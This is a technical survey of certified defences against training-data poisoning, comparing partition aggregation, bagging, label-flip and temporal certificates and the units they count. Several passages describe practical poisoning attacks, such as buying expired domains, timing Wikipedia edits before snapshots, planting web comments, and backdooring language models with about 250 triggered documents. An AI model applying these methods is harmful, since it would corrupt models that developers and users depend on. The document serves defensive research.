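One way to find out how much a certificate understates robustness is to replace its worst-case assumption with a calculation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do this for label flips in their EnsembleCert framework.

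Suppose five models vote 3–2 for "cat" over "dog". The usual radius is 0, because the attacker needs to switch only one "cat" model. If switching the three "cat" models to "dog" would take 4, 7 and 9 label flips, the smallest successful attack takes 4, and the radius rises to 3. With many models and labels, finding the smallest attack is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items to reach a target value with the least total weight. The researchers show that it can be solved in polynomial time, so the computation does not grow exponentially with the number of models.

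Flip counts are hard to compute for a neural network. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam et al., 2025) gave the first exact certificate of this kind for neural networks, but it is practical only for a few hundred training examples. That method and the one by Mohgaonkar and colleagues both rely on the mathematical equivalence between an infinitely wide network and a simpler model that compares each new input with the training examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also add strong regularization, a training penalty that limits the influence of any one example. For two classes, the prediction then reduces to a sum of the training labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to the input. The best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, one after another, until the sum changes sign.

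This works on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. For one type of model with strong regularization, the median certified number of label flips on that dataset was 219 with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only the test images that the ensemble classified correctly.

As the number of partitions grows, the new certificate and the usual one converge. When each partition has very little data, a single label flip can change a base model's prediction, so the worst-case assumption becomes accurate. The robustness that the usual radius misses is mostly in ensembles with few partitions and plenty of data for each model.

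Some results cast doubt on the value of partitioning. On CIFAR-10, a single model trained on all the data had some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi's evaluation certified nothing beyond 500. On MNIST restricted to the digits 1 and 7, a single model kept almost 80% certified accuracy at a budget where the best ensemble had fallen to zero.

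These comparisons depend heavily on the type of model. With weak regularization, more partitions still improved the median. The networks were also simple. On CIFAR-10 they had one hidden layer and took as input image features from a separate network trained without labels. The certificate is exact only in the limit of infinite width, because a finite network's outputs approach those of the idealized model only as its layers get wider.

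### Exact answers for very small models

For a finite model and a specific training run, Sosnin and colleagues can close the gap between certified and actual robustness, but only at a tiny scale. Their solver searches for more damaging attacks while lowering an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When the strongest attack it has found does as much damage as the bound allows, that attack is provably the best one and the certificate is exact.

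The models had a single linear layer, and the training sets had 80 examples (flower measurements), 100 (an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes) and 320 (diabetes progression). Each run was limited to one hour. On the crescents, the solver proved its attacks optimal only up to five flipped labels. For larger attacks it still gave a valid upper bound, but there was a gap between the bound and the best attack found.

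The existing looser methods certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting Sosnin and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the small size of the datasets, since earlier work had used larger ones. But the exact method certified useful accuracy for some of the same models, so at least some of the zeros came from loose bounds.

The techniques that tightened the upper bound did little to help the solver find better attacks. To find those, the researchers needed a separate search that swapped a few poisoned and clean examples at a time and retrained the model. A defender who wants to know the true limit has to improve both the certificate and the attack, largely by separate methods.

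### Bounds for linear classifiers

On larger datasets, the two sides can remain far apart even for simple models. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The attacker may flip training labels but does not know how the victim trains the model. They measure robustness as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the target input the label the attacker wants.

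They prove that computing this number is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their tool, RobustRange, instead computes a bound on each side:

- For the lower bound, it splits the training data into small parts, finds the exact minimum number of flips for each part, and adds these minimums. A classifier that meets the attacker's goal on the full dataset must also meet it on every part, so the true number cannot be smaller than the sum.
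- For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the target input with the attacker's label and trains a classifier on the result. If this classifier gives the target the desired label, the number of original training examples that it misclassifies is a sufficient number of flips.

The researchers ran the tool on 15 datasets with between 1,335 and 80,136 training examples. The averages over the test inputs show how wide the range can be:

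| Dataset | Training examples | Average lower bound (flips) | Average upper bound (flips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 and 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,389.91 |
| Loan prediction | 11,200 | 111.21 | 3,548.16 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 |

The upper bound can be very low for individual inputs. In the digits dataset, the tool found a "0" that a linear classifier could misclassify as a "4" after only two label changes. The lower bounds are often zero. On the census data, the median lower bound was zero, although 5% of the test inputs had bounds above 500.

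Neither number directly predicts how a trained model will behave. The upper bound guarantees that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training will find it. When the researchers flipped the labels and trained a new model, the target received the attacker's label in only about 17% of cases on the digit data and 33% on the census data, but in nearly all cases on several of the text datasets.

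The lower bound counts the flips needed for a linear classifier to agree with every training label, but an ordinarily trained classifier disagrees with some labels when no line separates the classes perfectly. A real model could therefore change its prediction after fewer flips than the lower bound.

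## What counts as one change to the training set?

The bounds for linear classifiers count flipped labels, whereas the radius in partition aggregation counts inserted and deleted examples. The same number can therefore represent quite different amounts of tampering, and some ways of counting leave out whole kinds of attack.

An attacker can change a training set in four ways:

- Insert a new example.
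- Delete an existing example.
- Modify an existing example by changing its features, its label or both.
- Flip a label, which is a modification that leaves the features alone.

Label flips are worth listing separately because some attackers can only change labels. For instance, a dishonest worker hired to label photos may be unable to add photos or alter the photos themselves.

### Two ways to count

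Levine and Feizi use the symmetric difference, which counts a modified example as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. A label flip is a modification, so it also counts as two.

In the earlier vote of 30 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for "fox", the radius was 9. This covers up to nine insertions and deletions in total, but only four modifications. If the attacker alters an image so that the hash function sends it to a different partition, one model loses an example and another gains one, so both votes may change. Five such modifications could switch ten votes from "cat" to "dog", changing the prediction to "dog" by 22 votes to 20.

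In their work on bagging, Jia and colleagues define the distance as max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|, where |D ∩ D′| is the number of examples that the two datasets share. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and modifications that turns D into D′. A modification counts as one change, and so does deleting one example and inserting an unrelated one. For *a* insertions and *b* deletions, the distance is the larger of *a* and *b*, while the symmetric difference is *a* + *b*. An attacker who deletes nine images and inserts nine unrelated ones has therefore made 9 changes by this count and 18 by symmetric difference.

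Both methods gave a radius of 9 for the same vote proportions, but bagging's guarantee is stronger, except that it has a small probability of failing. It covers every attack that the other method's guarantee covers, as well as attacks that replace up to nine images.

### Why modifications hurt bagging most

Bagging's radius in that example was 9 for an attacker who can make any kind of change, 15 for one who can only insert and 22 for one who can only delete, because each action affects the vote differently.

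After a deletion, the defender draws subsamples only from clean examples. The deletion removes some subsamples from the vote, and in the worst case they all favored "cat", but it adds none that favor "dog". If a share q of the original subsamples contained a deleted image, the gap then shrinks by q rather than 2q.

After an insertion, the models trained on clean subsamples vote as before but make up a smaller share of the total. In the worst case, all the other models vote for "dog". With 15 inserted images and subsamples of 1,000, about 26% of the subsamples contain at least one inserted image. In that worst case, "cat" falls from 60% of the votes to 44.5% and "dog" rises from 24% to 43.7%, so "cat" barely wins.

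Modifying an example does both kinds of damage, since it removes subsamples that favored "cat" and adds others that favor "dog". In Jia and colleagues' experiments, certified accuracy was the same whether the attacker could only modify examples or could also insert and delete them.

Partition aggregation gives no such discount for deletions, because its proof gives up the vote of any model whose partition changes.

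### Counting votes instead of examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, write the exchange rate into the budget itself:

r = insertions + deletions + 2 × modifications.

Hash bagging generalizes partition aggregation, in which one hash function splits the data into parts. If the defender wants more models without giving each one less data, hash bagging uses a second hash function to split the same data differently. The budget r is the largest number of parts that the attacker can affect within each split.

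With two splits of the training data, one insertion can change two votes. Chen and colleagues compared 20 models with 40 on a banking dataset, training each model on 5% of the data. The certified results were roughly equal, because an insertion could affect one of 20 votes or two of 40. A defender therefore has to know how many votes each change can affect, as well as how many changes the attacker can make.

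### Certificates for label flips

The symmetric difference counts a label flip as two changes, which overstates its effect in Levine and Feizi's system. Their hash function uses only the pixel values, so a relabeled image stays in its partition and only one vote can change. By the voting argument, a radius of 9 therefore covers nine flips, not four. If the hash function also used the label, a flip could move the image and affect two partitions.

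They also built a variant for attackers who can only flip labels. Since such an attacker cannot touch the images, every base model can learn from all the images without their labels, plus the labels in its own partition. This is semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. The steps are:

1. Sort all the images by pixel values, ignoring the labels.
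2. Deal them out to the k partitions in turn, like cards. A label flip cannot change the order, so it affects exactly one partition.
3. Train one network on all the images without labels, so that it learns useful visual features.
4. For each partition, train a classifier that uses these features and only that partition's labels.
5. Take a vote and compute the radius with the same formula as before. The radius now counts label flips.

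The theorem also assumes that no image appears twice with different labels. The defender can check this, and label flips cannot cause it.

The table sets the results beside the general certificates. Both columns of radii are medians over the test set.

| Dataset | Partitions | General radius (insertions and deletions) | Label-flip radius | Accuracy of the label-flip version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
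| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 485 | 95.62% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 645 | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 25 | 90.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 124 | 90.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 392 | 89.02% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 25 | 97.09% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 50 | 96.76% |

The difference is greatest on CIFAR-10, where 50 images are far too few to learn from but 50 labels are enough once a model has good features. With 1,000 partitions, the base models averaged 75.83% accuracy, compared with 23.20% in the general version. An earlier label-flip defense by Rosenfeld and colleagues had a median certificate of 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST.

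Hashing the images without their labels instead of sorting them also works, but it gave slightly smaller radii (606 flips on MNIST and 387 on CIFAR-10) because the partitions were less equal in size.

On MNIST restricted to the digits 1 and 7, a special version classified 95.5% of images correctly and certified all of those against 5,952 flips among the 13,007 labels. It first sorts the images into two clusters without using any labels. Each label then counts as one vote on which cluster is the ones and which is the sevens, so an attacker has to flip nearly half of the labels to change the result.

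These numbers hold only if the images can be trusted, because every base model uses the same ones. Inserting one image would also shift every later image in the sorted order. A certificate for 645 label flips therefore gives no protection against even one new or altered image.

### Certificates that leave out an action

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang's bound for sanitization covers only additions to the training set. A defender can't rely on it against deletions by treating the remaining data as the clean data, because the bound also requires the clean data to resemble the data the model will be used on, and an attacker who chooses what to delete can prevent that.

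Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, make the opposite choice. Their attacker may replace examples but not insert or delete any, so the training set keeps its size. They describe the attacker with four numbers, which they call a threat vector:

- the number of training examples that the attacker may corrupt;
- how far the features of each corrupted example may move;
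- whether the labels of those examples may change (0 for no, 1 for yes);
- how far the attacker may move the test input.

The same four numbers can express several of the earlier threat models. In the table, N is the number of corrupted examples, and the distances are the limits Rose and Oprea set in their MNIST experiments.

| Attacker | Corrupted examples | Feature distance | Label change | Test input distance |
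|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces whole examples, as in bagging | N | unlimited | 1 | 0 |
| Flips labels only | N | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alters images slightly | N | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alters images slightly and may relabel them | N | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alters images slightly and adds a trigger to the test input | N | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A single radius cannot capture this, because tightening one limit can increase the amount of tampering the defense tolerates along another.

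### How a size limit helps the defender

A size-limited certificate assumes that each changed example stays close to its original. On MNIST, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 1 allows an attacker to turn one pixel from black to white or to change all 784 pixels by about 0.036 each.

Limiting how much an attacker can alter each example does not strengthen plain bagging's guarantee, because its proof treats a slightly altered example like any other poison. Rose and Oprea make the limit useful by adding random noise to the training examples. If the noise is large compared with the change, a model usually cannot distinguish the altered example from the original.

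The proof compares the probability distribution of noisy subsamples that the defender could draw from the clean data with the distribution of those the defender could draw from the poisoned data. It measures the difference with an f-divergence, which applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0 to the ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions give to each outcome, then averages the results over one of the distributions. If the distributions are identical, the divergence is 0. If it is small, no vote share can differ much between the two, whatever the learning algorithm does.

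The total variation distance, from the argument for the lethal dose conjecture, is an f-divergence. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ and a limit of ε on the distance each example may move, it is at most

τ = Σ P(s) · δ(ε√s / σ), with δ(t) = 2Φ(t/2) − 1.

The sum is over s, the number of corrupted examples in a subsample. P(s) is the probability of drawing exactly s of them, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The prediction is safe if the gap between the leading label and the runner-up exceeds 2τ.

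Take the earlier example of 50,000 images, subsamples of 1,000 and a gap of 36 percentage points. With no size limit, δ is 1 whenever s is at least 1, and nine replaced images give τ = 16.5%, the same as in plain bagging. If ε equals σ, δ for one corrupted image is 0.38, and nine images give τ = 6.5%. The certificate then covers 27 replaced images instead of 9. This assumes that the noise does not narrow the gap, although in practice it usually makes the base models less accurate. Rose and Oprea's full method uses a sharper family of divergences, which could only increase the number of images covered.

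The benefit disappears quickly as the limit grows. In their MNIST experiments with σ = 0.5, the radius was much larger with a limit of 1 than with no limit, but with a limit of 2 it was nearly the same as for plain bagging. This is because δ for one corrupted image rises from 0.68 at a limit of 1 to 0.95 at a limit of 2, where the noise hides almost nothing.

### What the experiments certified

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST ones and sevens, with a limit of 1 on changes to both the training images and the test input, their method kept a certified accuracy of over 45% when the attacker could corrupt 2% of the training set, or about 260 images. An older defense called RAB, which adds noise to the whole training set without subsampling, had no useful certified accuracy when the attacker could corrupt more than 0.5% of the training set.

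The 45% is less impressive than it looks because a classifier that ignored its training data and always answered "1" would be right about half the time on this task, however much of that data was poisoned.

Against attackers who could also change labels, adding noise to the labels improved on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks. In the task of telling ones from sevens, strong noise on both images and labels extended the certificate to 3.5% of the training set. With ten classes, random label changes destroyed too much of the information needed to train the models.

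RAB limits the total distance that all the training data moves, rather than the distance for each example. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, so covering N examples that each move by ε requires a total of at least ε√N. A total of 2 covers one image that moves by 2, four that move by 1 each, or sixteen that move by 0.5 each. According to Levine and Feizi, RAB's largest certificate on the 13,007 ones and sevens was a total of two pixels.

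### Why insertions escape a size limit

A size-limited certificate, which limits how far existing examples can move, does not apply to new examples, because a new example has no original to measure a distance from. If an attacker uploads a photo of a dog with the label "cat", the dataset contains no clean version of that photo. An attacker who can create accounts or publish web pages can add as many such photos as the system will accept without exceeding the limit.

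The defender could instead treat the poison as a small change to an unaltered, correctly labeled photo that the attacker would otherwise have uploaded. The certificate would then show that the alteration did not change the prediction. This assumption is reasonable if the attacker only adds faint patterns to ordinary photos, but it fails if the photo or its label was wrong from the start.

Excluding insertions matters much less when there is no size limit, because replacing an example is already the worst action against bagging.

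### Converting one attack into each unit

The table uses an invented example, a spam filter that learns from 10,000 labeled emails. It shows the size of each attack in five different units. A dash means that a certificate in that unit gives no guarantee against the attack.

| Attack | Symmetric difference | Bagging distance | Label flips | Replacements | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert 12 emails | 12 | 12 | – | – | 12 |
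| Delete 12 emails | 12 | 12 | – | – | – |
| Rewrite the text of 12 emails | 24 | 12 | – | 12 | – |
| Flip the labels of 12 emails | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 | – |
| Delete 12 emails and insert 12 others | 24 | 12 | – | 12 | – |
| Rewrite 12 emails and insert 12 others | 36 | 24 | – | – | – |

Chen and colleagues' budget gives the same values as the symmetric difference. The replacement column applies when the certificate allows label changes and every replacement stays within any size limit.

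Suppose each certificate has a radius of 20. The symmetric-difference certificate covers the first two attacks, and also the label flips if its hash function ignores labels. The bagging certificate covers the first five attacks. The label-flip certificate covers only the label flips.

### Mistakes in comparing radii

A larger radius can be a weaker guarantee if it covers fewer kinds of change. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi report a median certified radius of 645 label flips and another of 509 insertions and deletions. The radius of 509 also covers 254 arbitrary modifications, including changes to the images, while the radius of 645 covers only changes to labels.

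Percentages are especially easy to misread because papers calculate them from different totals. Chen and colleagues list budgets from 5% to 25% of the number of models. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, a 10% budget is five insertions into a training set of 50,000, or 0.01% of the data. In Rose and Oprea's results, 2% means 2% of the training examples.

Some older certificates count individual values, such as pixels and labels, instead of examples. An MNIST example has 784 pixels and one label, so Jia and colleagues divide such a certificate by 785 and round down. A guarantee against 784 changed values therefore does not cover even one fully rewritten example. The conversion is fair when the attacker rewrites whole examples, but it understates how well these certificates protect against an attacker who changes a few pixels in many images.

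Two medians can also cover different sets of inputs. Levine and Feizi's median of 392 label flips on CIFAR-10 covers all test images, so a misclassified image counts as having no certificate. The medians of 219 and 173 flips from Mohgaonkar and colleagues leave out misclassified images, so they are higher than they would be on Levine and Feizi's measure.

Finally, a budget may apply to each test input separately, as in Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy, or to all of them together. A real attacker poisons the training set only once, so Chen and colleagues calculate how many predictions a single set of changes could alter. For hash bagging on CIFAR-10 with 50 models and a budget of five, this calculation raised certified accuracy from 58.64% to 61.47% without changing the models or the budget.

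## What if one attacker controls many data points?

Symmetric difference, bagging distance and label flips all count training examples, but attackers often control many examples at once. The owner of a website controls every page on it, and a person with a hundred accounts controls everything those accounts post. A radius of nine examples protects against such an attacker only if they change nine examples or fewer.

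### What a small budget could buy

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how much of ten popular image datasets a stranger could take over. The maintainers publish only a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each image, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to distribute the images themselves. Users download the images from the original sites. If a site's owner has stopped paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put new images at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one version of the data and later users download another.

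The table shows what $1,000 could buy. The shares in the fourth column are minimums, and the last column gives each share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
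| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,400 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,640 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |

For $60 a year, a buyer could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

The researchers bought six domains for each dataset, but only to see who was still downloading the images. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, and they identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used this attack and found none. To measure the possible damage, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M without changing the captions and trained a model on that copy. The attack made the model give a chosen image the label they wanted in 60% of cases.

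Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Checking the hashes stops split-view poisoning but discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files.

Wikipedia is open to a different attack. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots. The English edition's snapshots are made on the 1st and 20th of each month by copying the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when an article will be copied. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverts it. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles this way, and between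 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker below these figures.

More recent work suggests that an attacker may be able to poison training data through website comments, without owning a site or editing an encyclopedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the training text for language models. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced existing comments with their own text, then applied the text extraction and filters of one open language model project. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of the pages that still had them.

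Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. To place 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to visit roughly 190,000 pages and post on the 6,300 or so with comment sections. The attacker would probably need more pages than that, because some sites would block an automated visitor.

These studies were simulations, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced poison that people are publishing online. Poison Fountain, a service that appeared in December 2025, generates text and code that read normally but contain errors. Website operators who oppose AI set up their servers to pass AI crawlers' requests to the service, so text from one source appears under many domain names. The researchers checked 322 of its documents by hand and found at least one factual or logical error in 68% of them. They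 also found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three addresses that served the output of Poison Fountain or similar tools.

### How many documents does an attacker need?

An attacker may need only a small number of poisoned data points, even for large models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

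The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This fits Wang and Feizi's observation that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters as well as the percentage.

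Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors and did not check whether they would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

The 250 documents fall between two of the certified radii given earlier, a median of 9 changes on CIFAR-10 and 509 on MNIST, but the comparison is loose. The certified models sort small images into ten classes after training on 50,000 or 60,000 examples, while the language models train on billions of words. The radii also hold against every attack, whereas 250 documents were enough for one particular attack. A better attack might need fewer, and a more complicated backdoor might need more.

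Researchers have begun to adapt voting to language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee of an unchanged prediction suits text badly, because a model can phrase the same answer in many harmless ways. Its method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, still relies on partition aggregation, but it certifies that poisoning cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output, such as a wrong dose.

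Voting might increase the number of documents needed for an attack like the one that took 250. Spread over 50 partitions, 250 documents would leave about five in each. If each base model took 250 documents to poison, an attacker who had to poison ten models would need 2,500. Nobody has shown that small base models would take 250 each, though, and the owner of a single website can easily publish 2,500 pages.

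### 200 pages and 50 partitions

Suppose that a defender hashes individual web pages into 50 partitions, and that one domain supplies 200 of the pages. Each page misses a given partition with probability 49/50, so all 200 miss it with probability (49/50)^200, which is about 1.8%. On average, the domain reaches

50 × (1 − 0.018) ≈ 49 partitions.

The earlier 30–12–8 vote had a radius of 9. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't protect against the domain's owner, who can influence almost every vote. The owner doesn't need all 200 pages, because about a dozen randomly assigned pages would reach more than nine partitions on average, and an attacker who knows the hash function needs only ten.

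The defender can fix this by hashing the domain name instead of the page. All 200 pages then go to the same partition, so the owner can change at most one vote, however many pages they add, delete or rewrite. A radius of 9 now covers changes to any nine domains, regardless of size.

The proof still holds because a page's partition depends only on the page's own domain, which the defender records when downloading it. Rewriting a page also now counts as one change instead of two, because the page stays in its partition. The same approach should also work for voting certificates for models that predict a number, such as those in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022), because they too assign each training example to exactly one base model.

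### Problems with counting domains

**Unequal partitions.** Some websites are far larger than others, so hashing by domain can leave most base models with less training data than hashing by page. Suppose a dataset has a million pages, 300,000 of them from one site, and there are 50 base models. Hashing by page gives each model about 20,000 pages. Hashing by domain gives one model about 314,000 and the other 49 about 14,000 each.

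Knowledge also becomes concentrated in fewer models. If nearly all the bird photos in a dataset come from one birdwatching site, only one of the 50 models will learn to recognize birds, and the vote will often misclassify birds. The certificates remain valid in both cases, but certified accuracy falls.

Shared platforms make this worse. Much of the public code on the web is on GitHub, and hashing by domain would send all the code on GitHub to one model. The defender could hash that code by account instead, but accounts are easier to create than domains. Zhang and colleagues mention a tool that already packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub.

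A certified radius of nine domains does not cover an attacker who buys ten. If the defense counts every image separately, the attacker looks for domains that offer the most images per dollar. Against domain hashing, the attacker would instead look for the ten cheapest domains in different partitions, whatever their size. Domain hashing therefore changes the price of an attack, which the defender can estimate by multiplying the cost of the cheapest domain that would get into the dataset by one more than the radius.

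With a fixed list of addresses like LAION-400M, the attacker can use only domains already on the list. With a new crawl, the attacker can register names chosen to hash to different partitions. The defender could discard pages from domains that changed hands recently, since public registration records often give the date. Carlini and colleagues used these records to search for past attacks. Discarding these pages would make the attack more expensive, but it wouldn't limit how many domains a patient attacker could buy.

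Hashing by domain fails when one attacker can post the same text on many sites that belong to other people. Comments planted on 250 pages from 250 different domains reach almost all 50 partitions, and the attacker doesn't have to buy any of the domains. Poison Fountain creates a similar problem, except that the domain owners cooperate.

A defender could group pages with similar text and send each group to one partition. Attackers sometimes put their poisons close together, for instance to get past an outlier filter, and the whole group would then count as one unit.

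Ordinary clustering can break the proof, however. Suppose the defender links any two pages that share enough text and puts all linked pages in one cluster. An attacker can merge two large clean clusters by inserting a page that shares enough text with both. This may move thousands of clean pages to a different partition, so a few such insertions can change many votes. The rule for hash functions applies here too, so a page's cluster must not depend on other pages that the attacker can change. One safe method is to hash a fingerprint computed from each page's text, but two pages that differ slightly can have different fingerprints and end up in different partitions.

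Attackers can also avoid repeating themselves. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, and 98% were unique. A planted comment is usually a small part of its page, so the pages as a whole look unrelated. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, removing duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived. They suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately from the main text, which would do more against this attack than any choice of partitions.

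On sites that accept anonymous posts, a defender has no reliable way to group posts by author. WordPress runs most of the comment sections that Graf and colleagues found. They set up their own copies of it with default settings and anonymous commenting allowed, and all three of their automated methods could post without logging in.

Requiring an account helps only if accounts are hard to get. In a Sybil attack, one person runs many accounts that appear to belong to different people. If accounts are free, a radius of nine accounts gives almost no protection. Requiring a phone number, a payment or a long posting history makes each account harder to get, though an attacker may be able to steal accounts that meet the requirement. One of the defenses that Carlini and colleagues propose for Wikipedia depends on a similar condition. They calculate that taking snapshots in a random order over 24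 hours would protect 89.5% of the articles, provided that attackers cannot use extra accounts to restore their edits automatically.

### Certificates that count contributors

Differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, gives another way to count people instead of examples. A randomized training procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The defender can define a record as everything that one person contributed. If training produces a model that answers "cat" with probability p and the runner-up with probability q, then after k contributors change all their data, "cat" is still the most likely answer if

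p · e^(−kε) > q · e^(kε), or k < ln(p/q) / (2ε).

With p = 60%, q = 24% and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so the guarantee covers four contributors, no matter how much data each one supplied. The defender has to estimate p and q by training many models, as in bagging. The defender also has to limit each person's influence on training and add noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

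*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) credits earlier researchers with showing that any differentially private learner has some provable robustness to poisoning, and with extending such guarantees to federated learning. Participants there train on their own devices and send in only changes to the model, so it is natural to count participants. These guarantees also depend on knowing that two participants are different people.

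Searches of arXiv for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no poisoning certificate that counts domains, sources or clusters of similar text. Recent certificates generally still count examples. For instance, none of the four numbers in Rose and Oprea's threat vector describes who supplied the data. For voting defenses, the obstacle is probably accuracy more than theory, since a defender can change what the certificate counts by changing the hash function's input. The defender would still need to measure how many predictions remain correct when whole domains are assigned to one model.

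### Counting time

An attacker who can obtain domains and accounts cheaply may still have limited time. Someone may have learned about a system only recently, or a moderator may shut down an attack after a few weeks. The temporal threat model sets no limit on the number of poisons and describes an attack by two measures:

- Earliness is how long before training the attack started.
- Duration is how long the attack lasted.

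An attack that began two years ago and stopped after a month has an earliness of two years and a duration of one month.

A defense called temporal aggregation turns these measures into a certificate by taking a vote among models trained on data from different periods. In the simplest version, the defender trains one base model on each of the last 50 months of data. An attack can affect at most nine models if it started within the last nine calendar months, or if it is older but lasted nine calendar months or less. If the vote is 30–12–8, the radius is 9 and the prediction is safe from both kinds of attack, even if the attacker inserted millions of examples. A nine-month attack that begins mid-month can touch ten calendar months, so the defender has to count the calendar months it touches.

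A single month may contain too little data to train a good model. If each model instead learns from three consecutive months, an attack that touches d months can affect up to d + 2 models, so a radius of 9 covers a duration of only seven months. The limit on earliness stays at nine months, because an attack confined to the last nine months affects only models whose data end in one of those months.

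Testing this defense on a shuffled dataset would hide the effect of time, so a benchmark for the temporal threat model simulates a developer who collects data continuously and releases an updated model at regular intervals. Time affects accuracy as well as security. If a product or news event is three months old, 47 of the 50 monthly models were trained on no data about it, so the vote will often be wrong about it.

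Splitting training data by domain and splitting it by month protect against nearly opposite attackers. One website that publishes poison for four years can affect almost every monthly model, but only one model if the data is split by hashing domains. A burst of poisoned comments on thousands of sites in one week can affect every domain-hashed model but only one or two monthly models.

#### Trusted timestamps

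The temporal certificate holds only if attackers cannot fake the dates. The owner of a web page can put any date on it, so 50 pages with false dates could reach all 50 monthly models. The defender should therefore use the date on which they, or an archive they trust, first stored the content.

A temporal certificate can't rely on the date an address entered a dataset, because the content at that address may change later. In split-view poisoning, an address listed in 2021 may deliver an image that a new owner uploaded yesterday. A hash recorded in 2021 would show that the image has changed, but without one, the defender would date the new image to 2021. A developer who downloads everything for the first time today has only today's date for all of it, and so has no temporal certificate unless an older archive can supply the dates.

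Edits to old material cause another problem. Suppose an attacker changes thousands of Wikipedia articles an hour before a snapshot. If the defender dates each article by its latest edit, the poisoned versions all go to the current month's model, but the clean versions disappear from earlier months' training data. This may change the votes of many models. To prevent it, the defender has to keep the earlier versions in place and add each edit as new data. This is possible with Wikipedia because it publishes the exact time of every edit.

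With these precautions, the attack on Wikipedia's snapshots is one of the easiest to certify against, because all the poison arrives within a day or so. Poison Fountain is much harder, because its developer has kept it running and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. If crawlers collected its output every month from December 2025, its poison reached a tenth monthly model in September 2026, one more than a radius of 9 allows.

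## Can shared preprocessing carry poison between partitions?

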